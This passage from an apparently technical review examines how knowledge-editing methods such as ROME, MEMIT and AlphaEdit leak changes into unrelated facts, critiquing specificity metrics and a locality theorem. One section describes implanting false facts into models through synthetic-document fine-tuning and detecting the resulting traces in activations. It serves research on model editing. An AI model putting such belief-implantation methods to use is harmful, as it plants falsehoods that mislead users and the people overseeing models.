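| AdaEdit | 99.0 | 84.1 | 1.09 | 62.4 | 48.0 | 2.19 | 13.8 |
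| PMET | 99.2 | 83.9 | 1.15 | 61.2 | 47.8 | 2.29 | 13.1 |
| RLEdit | 57.8 | 49.2 | 5.62 | 2.6 | 36.7 | 3.51 | 1.7 |

AlphaEdit and MEMIT are half a point apart on CounterFact's old-versus-new comparison, but AlphaEdit's KL is nearly 1.5 times MEMIT's. On zsRE, their order by token score is the reverse of their order by KL and top-1 overlap. The disagreement is larger for AdaEdit and PMET, which have the two best token scores of all ten editors but changed the most probable first token on about 86% of the questions.

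Liu and colleagues argue that specificity is mostly a property of the editor, so an editor should rank similarly on both data sets. The agreement between the two rankings was 0.97 for top-1 overlap, 0.75 for KL and 0.28 for the exact-answer score. It was −0.09 for the remaining answer-based scores, so their ranking on one data set did not predict their ranking on the other. The other two models show the same pattern. Average agreement was 0.62 for the whole-distribution scores and 0.11 for the answer-based scores on GPT-2 XL, and 0.72 and −0.18 on Qwen.

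Part of that gap comes from using different scores on the two datasets, since different scores are less likely to agree. The −0.09 sets the old-versus-new comparison on CounterFact against the token score on zsRE, because zsRE has no false new answer to compare. MEMIT, RECT, PRUNE and NAMET are also so close together that their order means little. A stable ranking is not necessarily correct either, since a score that always favored the editor that changed the least would be perfectly stable.

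On CounterFact, WISE has by far the lowest KL (0.09) and the highest overlap of the ten editors, mostly because so few of its edits took effect. Only 18.0% succeeded, compared with 7.6% for an unedited model. On Qwen the figures were 13.8% and 13.7%, so WISE had installed practically nothing. Liu and colleagues applied all the edits in one batch, which may not suit a system designed for edits that arrive one after another. KL is no better than the older scores for distinguishing a specific editor from one that does nothing.

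On zsRE, WISE has the best top-1 overlap of the ten but only the seventh-best KL. Its overlaps are nearly the same for *k* = 1, 5 and 10 (between 53 and 58), whereas MEMIT's rise from 46 to 72. We would expect this if WISE's gate sent roughly half of the questions to the original model and the rest to the side memory, which answered them very differently. The averages can't confirm this explanation, but it's possible that few individual questions have a KL near the mean of 1.75.

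### KL on unrelated text

A neighborhood prompt yields one distribution, at the point where the answer should begin. Researchers can also take ordinary text that has nothing to do with the edit, such as encyclopedia articles, conversations or code, and compare the two models at every position. For a text of *T* tokens the average is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, p'(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\bigr)$$

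where $x_{<t}$ is everything before position *t*.

Neighborhood prompts concentrate on the part of the complement where the edit is likely to spread, while random text samples the complement roughly in proportion to what people write. Random text is therefore better at revealing general damage, such as broken grammar or a change of style, but it rarely contains a position where the next token depends on a fact close to the edit. Most tokens in a paragraph follow from grammar and the preceding words, so an edit about the Louvre will hardly affect them.

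In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then measured KL divergence on prompts whose answers should have stayed the same, both at positions inside the prompt, before the model has to supply any fact, and at positions where the answer belongs. The last two columns give the share of answer tokens on which the model's top choice stayed the same, and the model's average score on five general benchmarks (62.1 for the unedited model).

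| Editor | KL inside the prompt | KL at the answer | Same top token | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 15.14 | 13.91 | 1.0 | 17.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 3.54 | 4.81 | 15.8 | 25.5 |
| UltraEdit | 3.22 | 4.52 | 6.4 | 60.8 |
| LocFT-BF | 2.48 | 10.14 | 1.9 | 41.9 |
| KLOD | 0.14 | 1.13 | 44.8 | 60.8 |

LocFT-BF fine-tunes a single matrix on all the edits together, and KLOD adds KL terms to the same procedure. After LocFT-BF, the divergence was about four times as high at the answer as inside the prompt. An average over all positions would mostly reflect the smaller changes inside the prompt, because a typical prompt has more tokens than its answer. After ROME, the divergence was about equally high at all positions, as we would expect from a model that has stopped working altogether.

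UltraEdit barely changed the model's score on the general benchmarks, but the model kept its top choice on only 6.4% of the answer tokens. Good general performance is therefore poor evidence that individual facts survived. KL and top-token agreement can also conflict. UltraEdit had a lower KL than AlphaEdit but changed the top choice more often.

Averaging becomes a bigger problem on long texts. Suppose a test covers 10,000 positions, and the divergence is 0.001 at all but one of them. At the remaining position, the unedited model gives "Paris" a probability near 100% and the edited model gives it less than 1%, so the divergence is about 5. The average is then 0.0015. An edit that caused a harmless divergence of 0.0015 at every position would have the same average, even though it changed no answer to "Rome".

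Jeong and colleagues also checked the distribution across individual cases and found that KLOD's advantage held from the median through the 99th percentile. Percentiles improve on the mean, but the 99th would still miss the "Paris" position in my example, which is one in 10,000. The maximum would include that position, though it depends on how much text the researchers test and doesn't measure changes in text they left out.

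### Limits of these scores

Liu and colleagues compare the models only at the last token of the question, just before the answer begins. If an instruction-tuned model starts its answer with "The Eiffel Tower is located in", the first token is "The" both before and after the edit, and the city comes several tokens later. The edit could then change the city and leave every score in the study nearly perfect. They concede that the method misses longer-range dependencies and alternative continuations, but they consider it a good compromise between completeness and ease of use.

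Small changes can also add up over a long reply. When averaged over text that the unedited model generates, the per-token KL divergences sum to the divergence for the whole reply. A mean of 0.01 nats per token therefore comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens.

These scores also count harmless rewording as change. If the unedited model would begin with "Massachusetts" and the edited one begins with "MIT", KL rises and top-1 overlap is zero for that question, although the answer is the same. This is awkward for Liu and colleagues, who object to exact matching for much the same reason. Their definition of specificity partly addresses the problem, since it requires the score to reflect only the difference that the edit made, and a change of wording is such a difference. That is consistent with the strict requirement, but it makes their zsRE results hard to interpret. The top token changes on 56% of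 the questions, which may reflect some lost knowledge and some shift to shorter answers, and neither KL nor the overlap distinguishes them.

Neither score comes with a threshold. MEMIT's 0.43 on CounterFact is close to the second worked case above, in which "Paris" fell from 0.90 to 0.50, but an average of 0.43 could also come from large changes on a few prompts and none on the rest. Liu and colleagues introduced the overlap because KL values are hard to interpret intuitively. A percentage is easier to read, but they don't say what percentage would be acceptable, and they describe their scores as more informative rather than definitive. The acceptable level presumably depends on the use, since rewording that would break a program expecting a fixed format could be acceptable in a chatbot.

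Finally, as under the strict requirement, a model that keeps a wrong answer gets full marks. Llama disagreed with zsRE so often that a perfect score on those questions would mostly mean preserving answers that the data set counts as wrong. Liu and colleagues accept this, since their definition deliberately avoids any outside standard of truth. I think they are right to separate whether other answers stay unchanged from whether they are true, because an edit is not meant to correct other facts. But anyone who wants to know whether the edited model is more accurate overall still needs the older kind of test.

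### What editing papers report

Papers that propose new editors have been slow to adopt these scores. In March 2026, *MetaKE* (2026) still used the Neighborhood Score to measure specificity on CounterFact. In June, *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used both KL and top-k overlap, but put them in an appendix.

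In their main table, Huang and colleagues report that their method scored 35.6 for specificity on zsRE with Llama 3, against 33.8 for the best competitor. This difference is hard to interpret, because Liu and colleagues' unedited Llama scored only about 38.5 on zsRE's token score. Elsewhere in the paper, Huang and colleagues use a better answer-based measure, which counts a fact as damaged only if the model had it right before the edit, and so avoids the objection about facts the model never knew. By this measure, five editors on GPT-J damaged an average of 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same.

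In August, Jeong and colleagues reported the share of top tokens that match the unedited model's as their main result, and used KL divergence to explain it. *MuEdit* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports locality as top-1 accuracy and uses "specificity" to mean the success of the edit itself. Its best locality on zsRE with Llama 3 is 63%, but its results table has no row for the unedited model, so readers can't tell how much of the 37% shortfall the edits caused.

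## Why changing shared weights alters other facts, and which facts it alters

A ROME edit changes one weight matrix, but the model uses that matrix at every token. The edit is limited to the Louvre only to the extent that the matrix's outputs for other subjects' keys stay the same. A few lines of algebra show how much the output changes for each key.

### The leak fraction

Write $W$ for the matrix before the edit, $k_*$ for the Louvre's key and $v_*$ for the output vector that makes the model continue with "Rome". Meng and colleagues look for a new matrix that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and otherwise disturbs the outputs for a large sample of keys from ordinary text as little as possible, in total squared distance. If those sampled keys form the columns of a matrix $K$, and $C = KK^\top$, the solution is

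$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

$C$ summarizes how heavily the sampled keys use each direction. Multiplying the new matrix by any other key $k$ shows what the edit does to it:

$$\hat W k - Wk = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The edit changes the output for every key by the same vector, the difference between the Louvre's new and old outputs, multiplied by a number we can call the leak fraction. This fraction is 1 for the Louvre's own key and 0 for a key whose output the edit doesn't change. It can also be negative, or above 1 for a long key.

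For example, suppose keys have only two components, with $C = \text{diag}(4, 1)$ and $k_* = (1, 1)$. Then $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$, and the denominator is 1.25.

| Key | Numerator | Leak fraction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | 1.25 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.8 |
| (4, −1) | 0 | 0 |

The sampled keys use the first direction more, so the formula puts most of the leak on the second. An editor that ignored $C$ would apply half of the change to each of (1, 0) and (0, 1). ROME's total squared leak over the sample is lower, at 4 × 0.2² + 1 × 0.8² = 0.8 instead of 1.25, but it leaks more into (0, 1). The average leak can therefore be low even when the leak into keys that ordinary text rarely produces is large.

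MEMIT's preservation weight λ doesn't change these fractions when there is only one edit. In the closed form that Liu and colleagues give for MEMIT and related editors, the edited key receives $s/(\lambda + s)$ of the intended change, where $s = k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$. Every other key's share shrinks by the same factor, so raising λ weakens the edit and the leak in the same proportion.

The leak fraction describes the output of one matrix, not the model's answer. Later layers transform that output nonlinearly, so a leak fraction of 0.2 might change an answer that was only slightly more probable than the next candidate, but not one that was much more probable.

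### Why some edits cannot be isolated

Suppose an editor must leave the outputs for the keys $k_1, \dots, k_m$ exactly as they were. Its weight change $\Delta W$ must then satisfy $\Delta W k_i = 0$ for each of them. If the edited key is a combination of the protected ones, $k_* = a_1k_1 + \dots + a_mk_m$, then

$$\Delta W k_* = a_1\,\Delta W k_1 + \dots + a_m\,\Delta W k_m = 0$$

and the edit does nothing. In the example, (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the changes to those two keys must add up to the whole edit. ROME splits it 0.2 to 0.8 and the cruder editor splits it evenly. No editor that changes only this matrix can bring both to zero.

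If the edited key $k_*$ is not a linear combination of the protected keys, the edit can leave the outputs for those keys exactly unchanged. Part of $k_*$ is then perpendicular to every protected key, and the editor can make the change to the matrix respond only to that part. AlphaEdit's projection uses this idea.

With a large preservation sample, though, $k_*$ is normally a linear combination of the sampled keys. Keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 components, so any 6,400 linearly independent keys span the whole space, which includes every possible $k_*$. ROME's formula contains $C^{-1}$, which exists only when the sampled keys span the space, so wherever the formula applies, an edit must change the layer's output for at least some of those keys.

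The argument shows that some leak is unavoidable, but the leak can be small. If $r$ is the intended change in output at the edited key, the output for at least one protected key must change by $\|r\|/(|a_1| + \dots + |a_m|)$ or more. When $k_*$ is the sum of 100 protected keys, an edit might change the output for each by only 1% of $\|r\|$. Whether that matters depends on how it affects the rest of the model, although even a tiny change in probabilities would break the strict requirement.

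### A theorem on locality and generalization

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, tries to put a number on the unavoidable leak. The starting point is superposition, the hypothesis that a model packs more features (directions that stand for concepts or facts) into its activations than there are dimensions. Guo's matrix stores *n* features in *d* dimensions, each with a key $w_i$ of length about 1 and a value $v_i$. The ratio α = *n*/*d* is above 1. The main assumption is that the keys are nearly perpendicular:

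$$|\langle w_i, w_j\rangle| \le \frac{c}{\sqrt d}$$

for some constant *c*, with a similar upper limit on the sum of the squared overlaps. Guo then claims that any edit that fully replaces $v_i$ with $v_i'$ changes the outputs for the other features by at least

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt d}\,\|v_i' - v_i\|\left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\right)$$

on average. Guo calls this a conflict between locality and generalization, but "generalization" here means only that the matrix returns the new value for the edited key. It has nothing to do with rephrased questions.

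The proof begins with the smallest update that installs the new value. This update changes every other feature in proportion to the overlap between that feature's key and the edited feature's key. Canceling those changes imposes *n* − 1 conditions on a correction that has only *d* − 1 degrees of freedom per row, so Guo concludes that the leak cannot be removed for a fraction of about 1 − 1/α of the features.

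The theorem is false as stated. It assumes a maximum for the overlaps, but its proof needs a minimum. Suppose *d* = 3 and *c* = 1, the edited feature has the key (0, 0, 1), and three other keys lie in the horizontal plane at 120° to each other. No two of the four keys overlap by more than 0.5 in size, which is below the limit of 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. The formula gives an average leak of at least 0.14 times the edit, but an update that responds only to the third component installs the new value and leaves the other three outputs unchanged. Such an update exists because the conditions on it are compatible, even though they outnumber the unknowns.

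A version of the claim does hold if the keys spread evenly over all directions, in the sense that $\sum_j w_jw_j^\top = \alpha I$. Minimizing the total squared leak as ROME does then gives a root-mean-square leak per feature of about

$$\frac{\|v_i' - v_i\|}{\sqrt d}\sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}}$$

With Guo's values for Llama-2 7B (*d* = 4,096 and α ≈ 2.1), this comes to about 1.1% of the edit, close to the 0.9% from the original formula. So the dependence on √*d* is reasonable for evenly spread keys. It's less clear that the result applies to the matrix ROME edits, because that matrix's keys have 11,008 components in Llama-2 7B, which would be enough to isolate each of the roughly 8,600 features implied by Guo's values. The true number of features may be much higher, though.

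Guo also derives a budget for the number of edits before the accumulated disturbance exceeds a tolerance τ:

$$K^* = \frac{\tau\sqrt d}{c\,\eta\,(1 - 1/\alpha)}$$

where η is the average size of an edit. For Llama-2 7B this gives about 13. The formula adds the disturbances as if they all pointed the same way, yet this step of the proof treats them as independent. Independent disturbances partly cancel, and their total grows with the square root of the number of edits. The same inputs would then allow about 85 edits, and the budget would grow in proportion to *d* instead of √*d*.

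The experiments partly support the formula. Guo reports budgets of about 5 edits for GPT-2 Small and 13 for Llama-2 7B, a 2.6-fold increase, while √*d* grows 2.3-fold. The match for Llama-2 itself is weaker evidence, since Guo chose τ to fit the point at which forgetting becomes measurable. Guo's detailed results also don't quite agree with the summary. The model retained 90.8% of 5,000 trivia facts after 10 ROME edits and 84.1% after 15, so retention fell below 90% just after the tenth edit. For MEMIT, the predicted budget was 38 edits, but retention had already fallen to 83.7% after 25.

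The measurements show a gradual decline, although Guo describes the budget as a "hard ceiling". After 50 edits, the model retained 58% of the facts under ROME and 73% under MEMIT. The budget is better read as the point where damage crosses a chosen threshold.

### Other facts about the same subject

An average over all features also doesn't show which facts the leak affects most. ROME takes its key from the last token of the subject's name. In "The Louvre is located in" and "The Louvre was built in", that token comes before the relation, and a GPT model computes each token's activations only from the tokens up to that point. Both prompts therefore produce the same key, so an edit to the museum's location changes the edited layer's output at that token just as much when the prompt is about when the museum was built.

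Whether the model still gives the right date then depends on the new output vector. When Meng and colleagues search for that vector, they add a KL term that keeps the model's continuation of "The Louvre is a" close to the original. This helps the model keep treating the Louvre as a museum, but it does not directly protect the date, the architect or the number of visitors.

Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, tested this in models whose entire knowledge they controlled. They made up 200 entities and 50 relations, gave each five interchangeable names, and linked the entities in two kinds of graph. In the uniform graph, every pair of entities was equally likely to be linked. In the skewed graph, a few entities had many links and most had few, as in real data. They then trained small GPT-2-style models on three-token facts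 (subject, relation, object) until the models recalled about 99% of them, including in phrasings the models hadn't seen in training.

Each ROME edit replaced the object of one fact with a new entity. The researchers then checked the other facts about the same subject, and facts about other subjects with the same relation:

| Graph and model | Same subject: old beats new | Same subject: answer kept | Same relation: answer kept | Change received, same subject | Change received, same relation |
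|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 6 layers | 76.8% | 57.2% | 100.0% | 19.2 | 3.8 |
| Uniform, 12 layers | 89.8% | 39.6% | 99.8% | 8.4 | 5.3 |
| Uniform, 24 layers | 84.0% | 35.9% | 99.1% | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Skewed, 6 layers | 82.7% | 47.6% | 99.9% | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| Skewed, 12 layers | 82.3% | 24.8% | 99.9% | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Skewed, 24 layers | 48.9% | 16.5% | 99.8% | 5.9 | 4.7 |

ROME's edits damaged almost only facts about the edited subject. In the worst case, the model kept only about one in six of the subject's other facts, while facts about other subjects with the same relation were barely affected. CounterFact's neighborhood prompts therefore test the facts that ROME damages least.

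The old answer was also more probable than the new one far more often than the model gave the old answer. In the 12-layer model on the skewed graph, the old answer was more probable in 82.3% of cases, but the model gave it in only 24.8%. Most of the damaged facts had therefore changed to some third answer, which measures like the Neighborhood Score can't detect because they compare only the old and new answers.

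The last two columns give the average size of the change the edit made to the matrix's output. For facts with the same relation, the change was 20% to 80% as large as for facts about the same subject, yet the models still answered at least 99% of the same-relation facts correctly. A sizable leak inside the network can therefore leave the answers intact, so the leak fraction alone is a poor predictor of damage.

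Takahashi and colleagues also found that, in the skewed graph, editing a subject with more links reduced accuracy more, with a rank correlation between 0.82 and 0.94. Part of this may be because a subject with more facts has more that an edit can damage. In all six models, the facts about the edited subject that changed had relations more similar to the edited relation than the facts that didn't. In the 6-layer model on the uniform graph, for example, the average similarity was 0.59 for facts that changed and 0.49 for facts that didn't.

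Their other two predictors are weaker. They report that facts were consistently more vulnerable when their objects lay in crowded regions of the model's representation space, but the difference was tiny in most models and reversed in one. They also link damage to "distortion", which they compute as the edit's effect on the fact's final representation divided by its effect on the subject's representation. This link is close to circular, because when a fact's final representation changes a lot, the model's answer is likely to change too.

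These models are tiny, and the subject is always a single token at the start. Real prompts often put words before the subject, and later layers can combine many sources of information. The result still agrees in direction with Yao and colleagues' scores for ROME on GPT-J, though the damage there was much milder.

### Several edits to one subject

The same overlap makes it harder to change two facts about one person. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) used MEMIT to make the same total number of edits to GPT-J with one, two or three edits per subject. The more edits each subject had, the fewer of them took effect, both in the original wording and when rephrased. The Neighborhood Score stayed about the same, as did perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts ordinary text.

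In this experiment, a fall in edit success is also a failure of specificity, because later edits damage facts outside their scope. For example, if one edit changes a basketball player's team and another changes his citizenship, neither edit should affect the other fact. The neighborhood prompts don't detect this damage because none of them are about the player.

CounterFact averages only 1.1 edits per subject, too few to study the problem further. Duan and colleagues therefore built a benchmark with 22,064 edits to 4,503 subjects, about five each, and tested six editors on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B. ROME, MEMIT and PMET all did much worse when their edits shared a subject. Fine-tuning, MEND and KN were barely affected, but they were less effective editors to begin with.

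To find out whether later edits were overwriting earlier ones, the researchers ran sequences of edits in which the first and last either shared a subject or didn't. The first edit scored much lower when the last one had the same subject. The keys of two edits to the same subject also had a cosine similarity close to 1, meaning they pointed in nearly the same direction.

With a similarity that high and keys of about equal length, the leak fraction is also close to 1, so the second edit adds nearly its whole change to the output for the first. Installing both edits at once doesn't help, because one matrix can't return two different vectors for the same key. The least-squares solution gives at best the average of the two, with half of each intended change.

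### Facts learned by fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning changes many matrices over many steps, and no simple formula describes its leak. Experiments suggest that the leak follows a different pattern from ROME's. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, one per experiment, mixed into other training data. Each text led up to one of 12 keywords. One text associated joy with the color vermilion. After learning it, the model also used "vermilion" to describe human skin, sand and polluted water.

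The researchers call this priming. They measure it by dividing the keyword's probability after training by its probability before, then averaging this ratio over prompts on the same theme. Priming was much weaker, though still present, for prompts on other themes, such as jobs or countries, so the new word spread mostly to questions that call for the same kind of answer. Similarly, GPT-J fine-tuned on CounterFact gave the edit's new answer for most other subjects.

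The probability the model gave the keyword in the new text before training predicted the effect. Priming usually followed when that probability was below about one in a thousand, and there was little above that level. Three presentations of a text, spaced 20 training steps apart, were enough to produce the pattern. The researchers used each keyword in 110 different texts and tested it on the same prompts each time. The relationship held among texts that shared a keyword, so it isn't explained by the fact that a ratio can exaggerate changes in very small probabilities.

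The algebra for ROME offers an analogy. The leak is the fraction multiplied by the size of the intended change, so at the same fraction, an edit that needs a larger change does more damage. Takahashi and colleagues found a similar pattern in most of their models, where edits that moved the subject's representation further also reduced accuracy more. The analogy is only partial, because priming grew together with memorization of the text during the first five training steps in PaLM 2, but not in Gemma or Llama. Sun and colleagues write that the mechanism "still eludes" them.

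Two methods reduced priming. The first is to rewrite the text so that intermediate statements make the keyword less surprising. On the 48 texts that caused the most priming, this cut the median score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama. The second is to discard the largest 8% of the weight updates, which cut the median score by 96% in PaLM 2 and left memorization largely intact. The weights that change most are evidently not essential for storing the text, an odd result for which the researchers have no explanation.

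Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on thousands of documents instead of a single text. Another language model writes these documents, which include articles and textbook passages that treat a false claim as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with AlphaEdit on 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. Models trained on the documents often used the new fact in related tasks and defended it when challenged, whereas AlphaEdit performed poorly on nearly every test.

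The documents also made models bring up the fact where it didn't belong. One false fact was that the ALS drug Relyvrio had shown strong trial results and won unanimous approval. In the paper's examples, a model discusses Relyvrio's trial when asked how regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases, and mentions the drug again when asked about careers in healthcare policy. The researchers counted every mention of the topic, whether the model repeated the false version or the true one, so the count measures how readily models raised the subject, not how far the false claim had spread.

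Mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages reduced these mentions. Adding a short marker to the start of each document, and excluding the marker from the training loss, reduced them further. The model then learned to bring up the fact mainly after the marker. With both measures, it still mentioned the topic somewhat more often than the original model. A KL penalty on ordinary text also helped, but only at very high strength, and less than the marker did.

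The implanted fact also left traces in the model's activations on inputs where its answers gave no sign of the fact. Slocum and colleagues ran a small fine-tuned model and its original on 2,000 samples of web text and averaged the difference in their activations. Many of the words they decoded from this average related to the fact. When they added more of the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text that resembled the training documents. Training on fewer documents weakened the trace but also weakened the model's belief in the fact. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for five false facts, each trained with 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens.

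In November 2026, Sutradhar and Roger reported in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that training models on a false fact caused damage that no question about that fact would reveal. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 synthetic documents each, with one false fact per model. They then asked the models whether entities were real or fictional, including real ones, famous fictional ones such as Hogwarts, and ones the researchers had made up, such as the Ondari River. Their score is the average probability of "real" for the real entities minus the average for the fictional ones.

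The models trained on a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from fictional ones, while their scores on three general benchmarks stayed within noise of the original model's. This ability was scored as the difference between the two groups, so the score can't show whether the models had begun to accept fictional things as real or to doubt real ones. Another model, trained to accept whatever fact appeared in a special field of its prompt, kept most of the ability despite training on thousands of false facts. Its training data also included true facts and ordinary instructions with the original model's answers, and this variety may have protected it.

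## When mentioning the edited subject brings up the edited answer

ROME attaches its new output vector to the Louvre's key, so the edit acts at full strength wherever a text names the Louvre, even if the rest of the text is about something else. Inspecting outputs by hand, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found that after an edit placing the museum in Rome, GPT-2-medium would complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome" if the prompt had mentioned the Louvre. They call such side effects "loud facts". The edit also raised the model's highest logit, the raw score behind a token's probability, so it had done more than replace "Paris" with "Rome".

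### CounterFact+

The standard neighborhood prompts never name the edited subject, so they can't show whether mentioning it brings up the edited answer, a problem called a "loud fact". To test for this, the researchers started each prompt with a statement of the edit. For the Darrieux edit, a prompt states that her mother tongue is English and continues with "The native language of Montesquieu is", for which the correct answer is still French.

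These are the results for single edits to GPT-J, where constrained fine-tuning means fine-tuning one layer with a cap on how far each weight can move:

| Editor | Neighborhood Score, CounterFact | Neighborhood Score, CounterFact+ | KL, CounterFact (× 10⁻⁶) | KL, CounterFact+ (× 10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 63 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 | 3.5 | 18 |
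| MEMIT | 82 | 40 | 0.92 | 9.9 |

The unedited model also loses 20 points, so the raw drop overstates the harm the edits do. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suspect recency bias, a model's tendency to repeat what it has just read. Irrelevant entities in a prompt may also contribute, since *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) reports that they bring in their own associations even in ordinary models.

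The extra sentence also helps. With it, the old answer's average lead over the new one on the unedited GPT-J grew from 7 to 11 percentage points, although the old answer was ahead on fewer prompts. Presumably the sentence signals that the next word should be a language, which raises the probability of both French and English.

Comparing each editor with the unedited model on the same prompts is fairer. On CounterFact, ROME scores 4 points below the unedited model, MEMIT 1 point and constrained fine-tuning 4 points. On CounterFact+, the gaps are 30, 23 and 9 points. The old CounterFact test therefore did not detect most of the damage from ROME and MEMIT.

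Even this comparison is imperfect, because it gives the unedited model a sentence that contradicts what it learned, while it gives the edited model one that agrees with its edit. A better control would give the unedited model a sentence that agrees with what it learned, such as one about George Orwell's native language, but the study doesn't include this control.

The ranking also reverses, with MEMIT having the best Neighborhood Score on CounterFact and constrained fine-tuning the best on CounterFact+. The same switch from ROME or MEMIT to fine-tuning occurs on GPT-2-medium and GPT-2 XL. But fewer of fine-tuning's edits hold under rephrasing, so the higher score doesn't make it the better editor. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) later tested this on GPT-J and reports that only 45% of fine-tuning's edits held, against 99% for ROME and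 95% for MEMIT.

### How large the KL values really are

KL divergence compares the edited and unedited models on the same prompt, so it isn't affected by the unedited model's own drop. Adding the edit sentence multiplies the KL divergence on GPT-J by about 1.6 for constrained fine-tuning, 5 for ROME and 11 for MEMIT. On GPT-2 XL, the factors are about 22 for ROME and 31 for MEMIT. MEMIT's KL divergence on CounterFact+ is still slightly lower than fine-tuning's on that model (9.0 against 9.5), so the reversal is less complete than in the Neighborhood Scores.

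Pinsker's inequality shows that the published KL divergences are too small to be full sums over the vocabulary. If the absolute changes in all the token probabilities add up to *d*, the KL divergence is at least *d*²/2. On CounterFact+, ROME moved the average gap between the probabilities of the old and new answers on GPT-J from 0.11 to −0.12. That is a change of 0.23, so the average KL divergence must be at least 0.23²/2, or about 0.026 nats. The published value is 0.000018, less than a thousandth of that minimum.

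The likely cause is a default setting in PyTorch, the software library used by the code that Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues released. According to PyTorch's documentation, its KL function by default takes an average that isn't the true KL divergence. It is only an inference that the study used this default, but multiplying by the vocabulary size, as before, gives plausible values of 0.9 nats for ROME on CounterFact+ and 0.5 for MEMIT.

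If the inference is right, one MEMIT edit causes a divergence of about 0.05 nats on ordinary neighborhood prompts and about 0.5 when the prompt repeats the edit. Liu and colleagues measured 0.43 on ordinary prompts after 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that one edit can disturb a model's output as much when the prompt repeats the edit as thousands of edits do on ordinary prompts.

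### Attention drift

CounterFact+ prompts mention the subject, the relation and the new answer together, so they can't show which one causes the leak. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) added a test that names only the subject. For example, after editing a model to place the Eiffel Tower in New York, they asked it for the tower's color. They used 1,683 edits and had GPT-4 remove questions that the edit might reasonably affect. If an edit changes Carl Bosch's citizenship, his birthplace may change too, but his gender should not.

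Before editing, GPT-J gave the right answer a higher probability than the edit's new answer on 80% of these questions. After a ROME edit, it did so on 12%. The new answer then had an average probability of 48%, against 3% for the right one, even though the prompts never mention the new answer.

At each token, an attention head weights the earlier tokens and draws information from them. To predict the color of the Eiffel Tower, the model must combine what it has stored about the tower with the word "color". Wang and colleagues argue that the edited answer comes up because, after an edit, some heads put far too much weight on the last token of the subject's name, where the edited vector is, and too little on the rest of the question. They call this attention drift.

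They first looked for where the error enters. They ran the edited model on a prompt and stored its components' outputs, then ran the unedited model on the same prompt, substituting the stored outputs in six consecutive layers. On prompts built like those of CounterFact+, the edit lowered the right answer's probability by 5.26 percentage points. Substituting attention outputs in the middle and upper layers reproduced up to 3.74 points of this drop, and substituting outputs of the MLPs, the components that ROME edits, reproduced up to 4.59. The two figures overlap because the attention outputs already carry the effects of the edit made in an earlier layer.

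They then measured how far the attention weights had drifted. Total drift correlated with the new answer's probability at 0.62 on the questions about other relations and 0.49 on the CounterFact+ type. The size of the edited vector correlated less strongly, at 0.31 and 0.01. Drift toward the subject's last token, taken from the most affected head in each layer, correlated at 0.53 and 0.55, compared with 0.42 and 0.49 for drift toward the other tokens. These differences are modest, and a correlation could arise because stronger edits increase both drift and the new answer's probability.

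The causal test is more convincing. The researchers ran the edited model with its attention weights in ten consecutive layers replaced by those of the unedited model. This cut the new answer's probability by 54% and 90% in the two tests. Restoring only the weight that the final token gives to the subject's last token worked nearly as well. The edited vector remained in place, so much of the failure depends on how heavily the model attends to it.

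An edit can attract attention to its subject because ROME searches for whatever vector makes "New York" most probable, and making heads attend to the subject is one way to do that. Wang and colleagues tested this by blocking that route during the search, in 100 edits to GPT-2 XL. About half of the edits still worked almost perfectly, and their score on CounterFact+-style prompts rose from 16 to 40, against 56 for the unedited model. For the other half, the score rose from 9 to 38, but the share of successful edits fell from 98% to 71%. Apparently, ROME can easily insert some facts without this extra attention but relies on it for others.

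### Restraining attention during the edit

Their remedy, Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), adds a penalty to the search for the new vector. It applies only to heads whose weight on the subject's last token exceeds the highest weight that any head in that layer gave it before the edit. If $H_l$ is the set of these heads in layer $l$, the search minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(z) + \gamma \sum_l \sum_{h \in H_l} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(W_{l,h} \,\|\, W_{l,h}^{z}\bigr)$$

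where $\mathcal{L}$ is ROME's usual objective, $z$ is the candidate vector, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $W$ and $W^z$ are the final token's attention weights before and after the edit. Restraining only the overactive heads gave better edits and better specificity than restraining all of them.

These are the results with ROME. Each score is the share of prompts on which the desired answer beats its rival:

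| Model and editor | Rephrased edit | Other relations | Neighbor after edit sentence |
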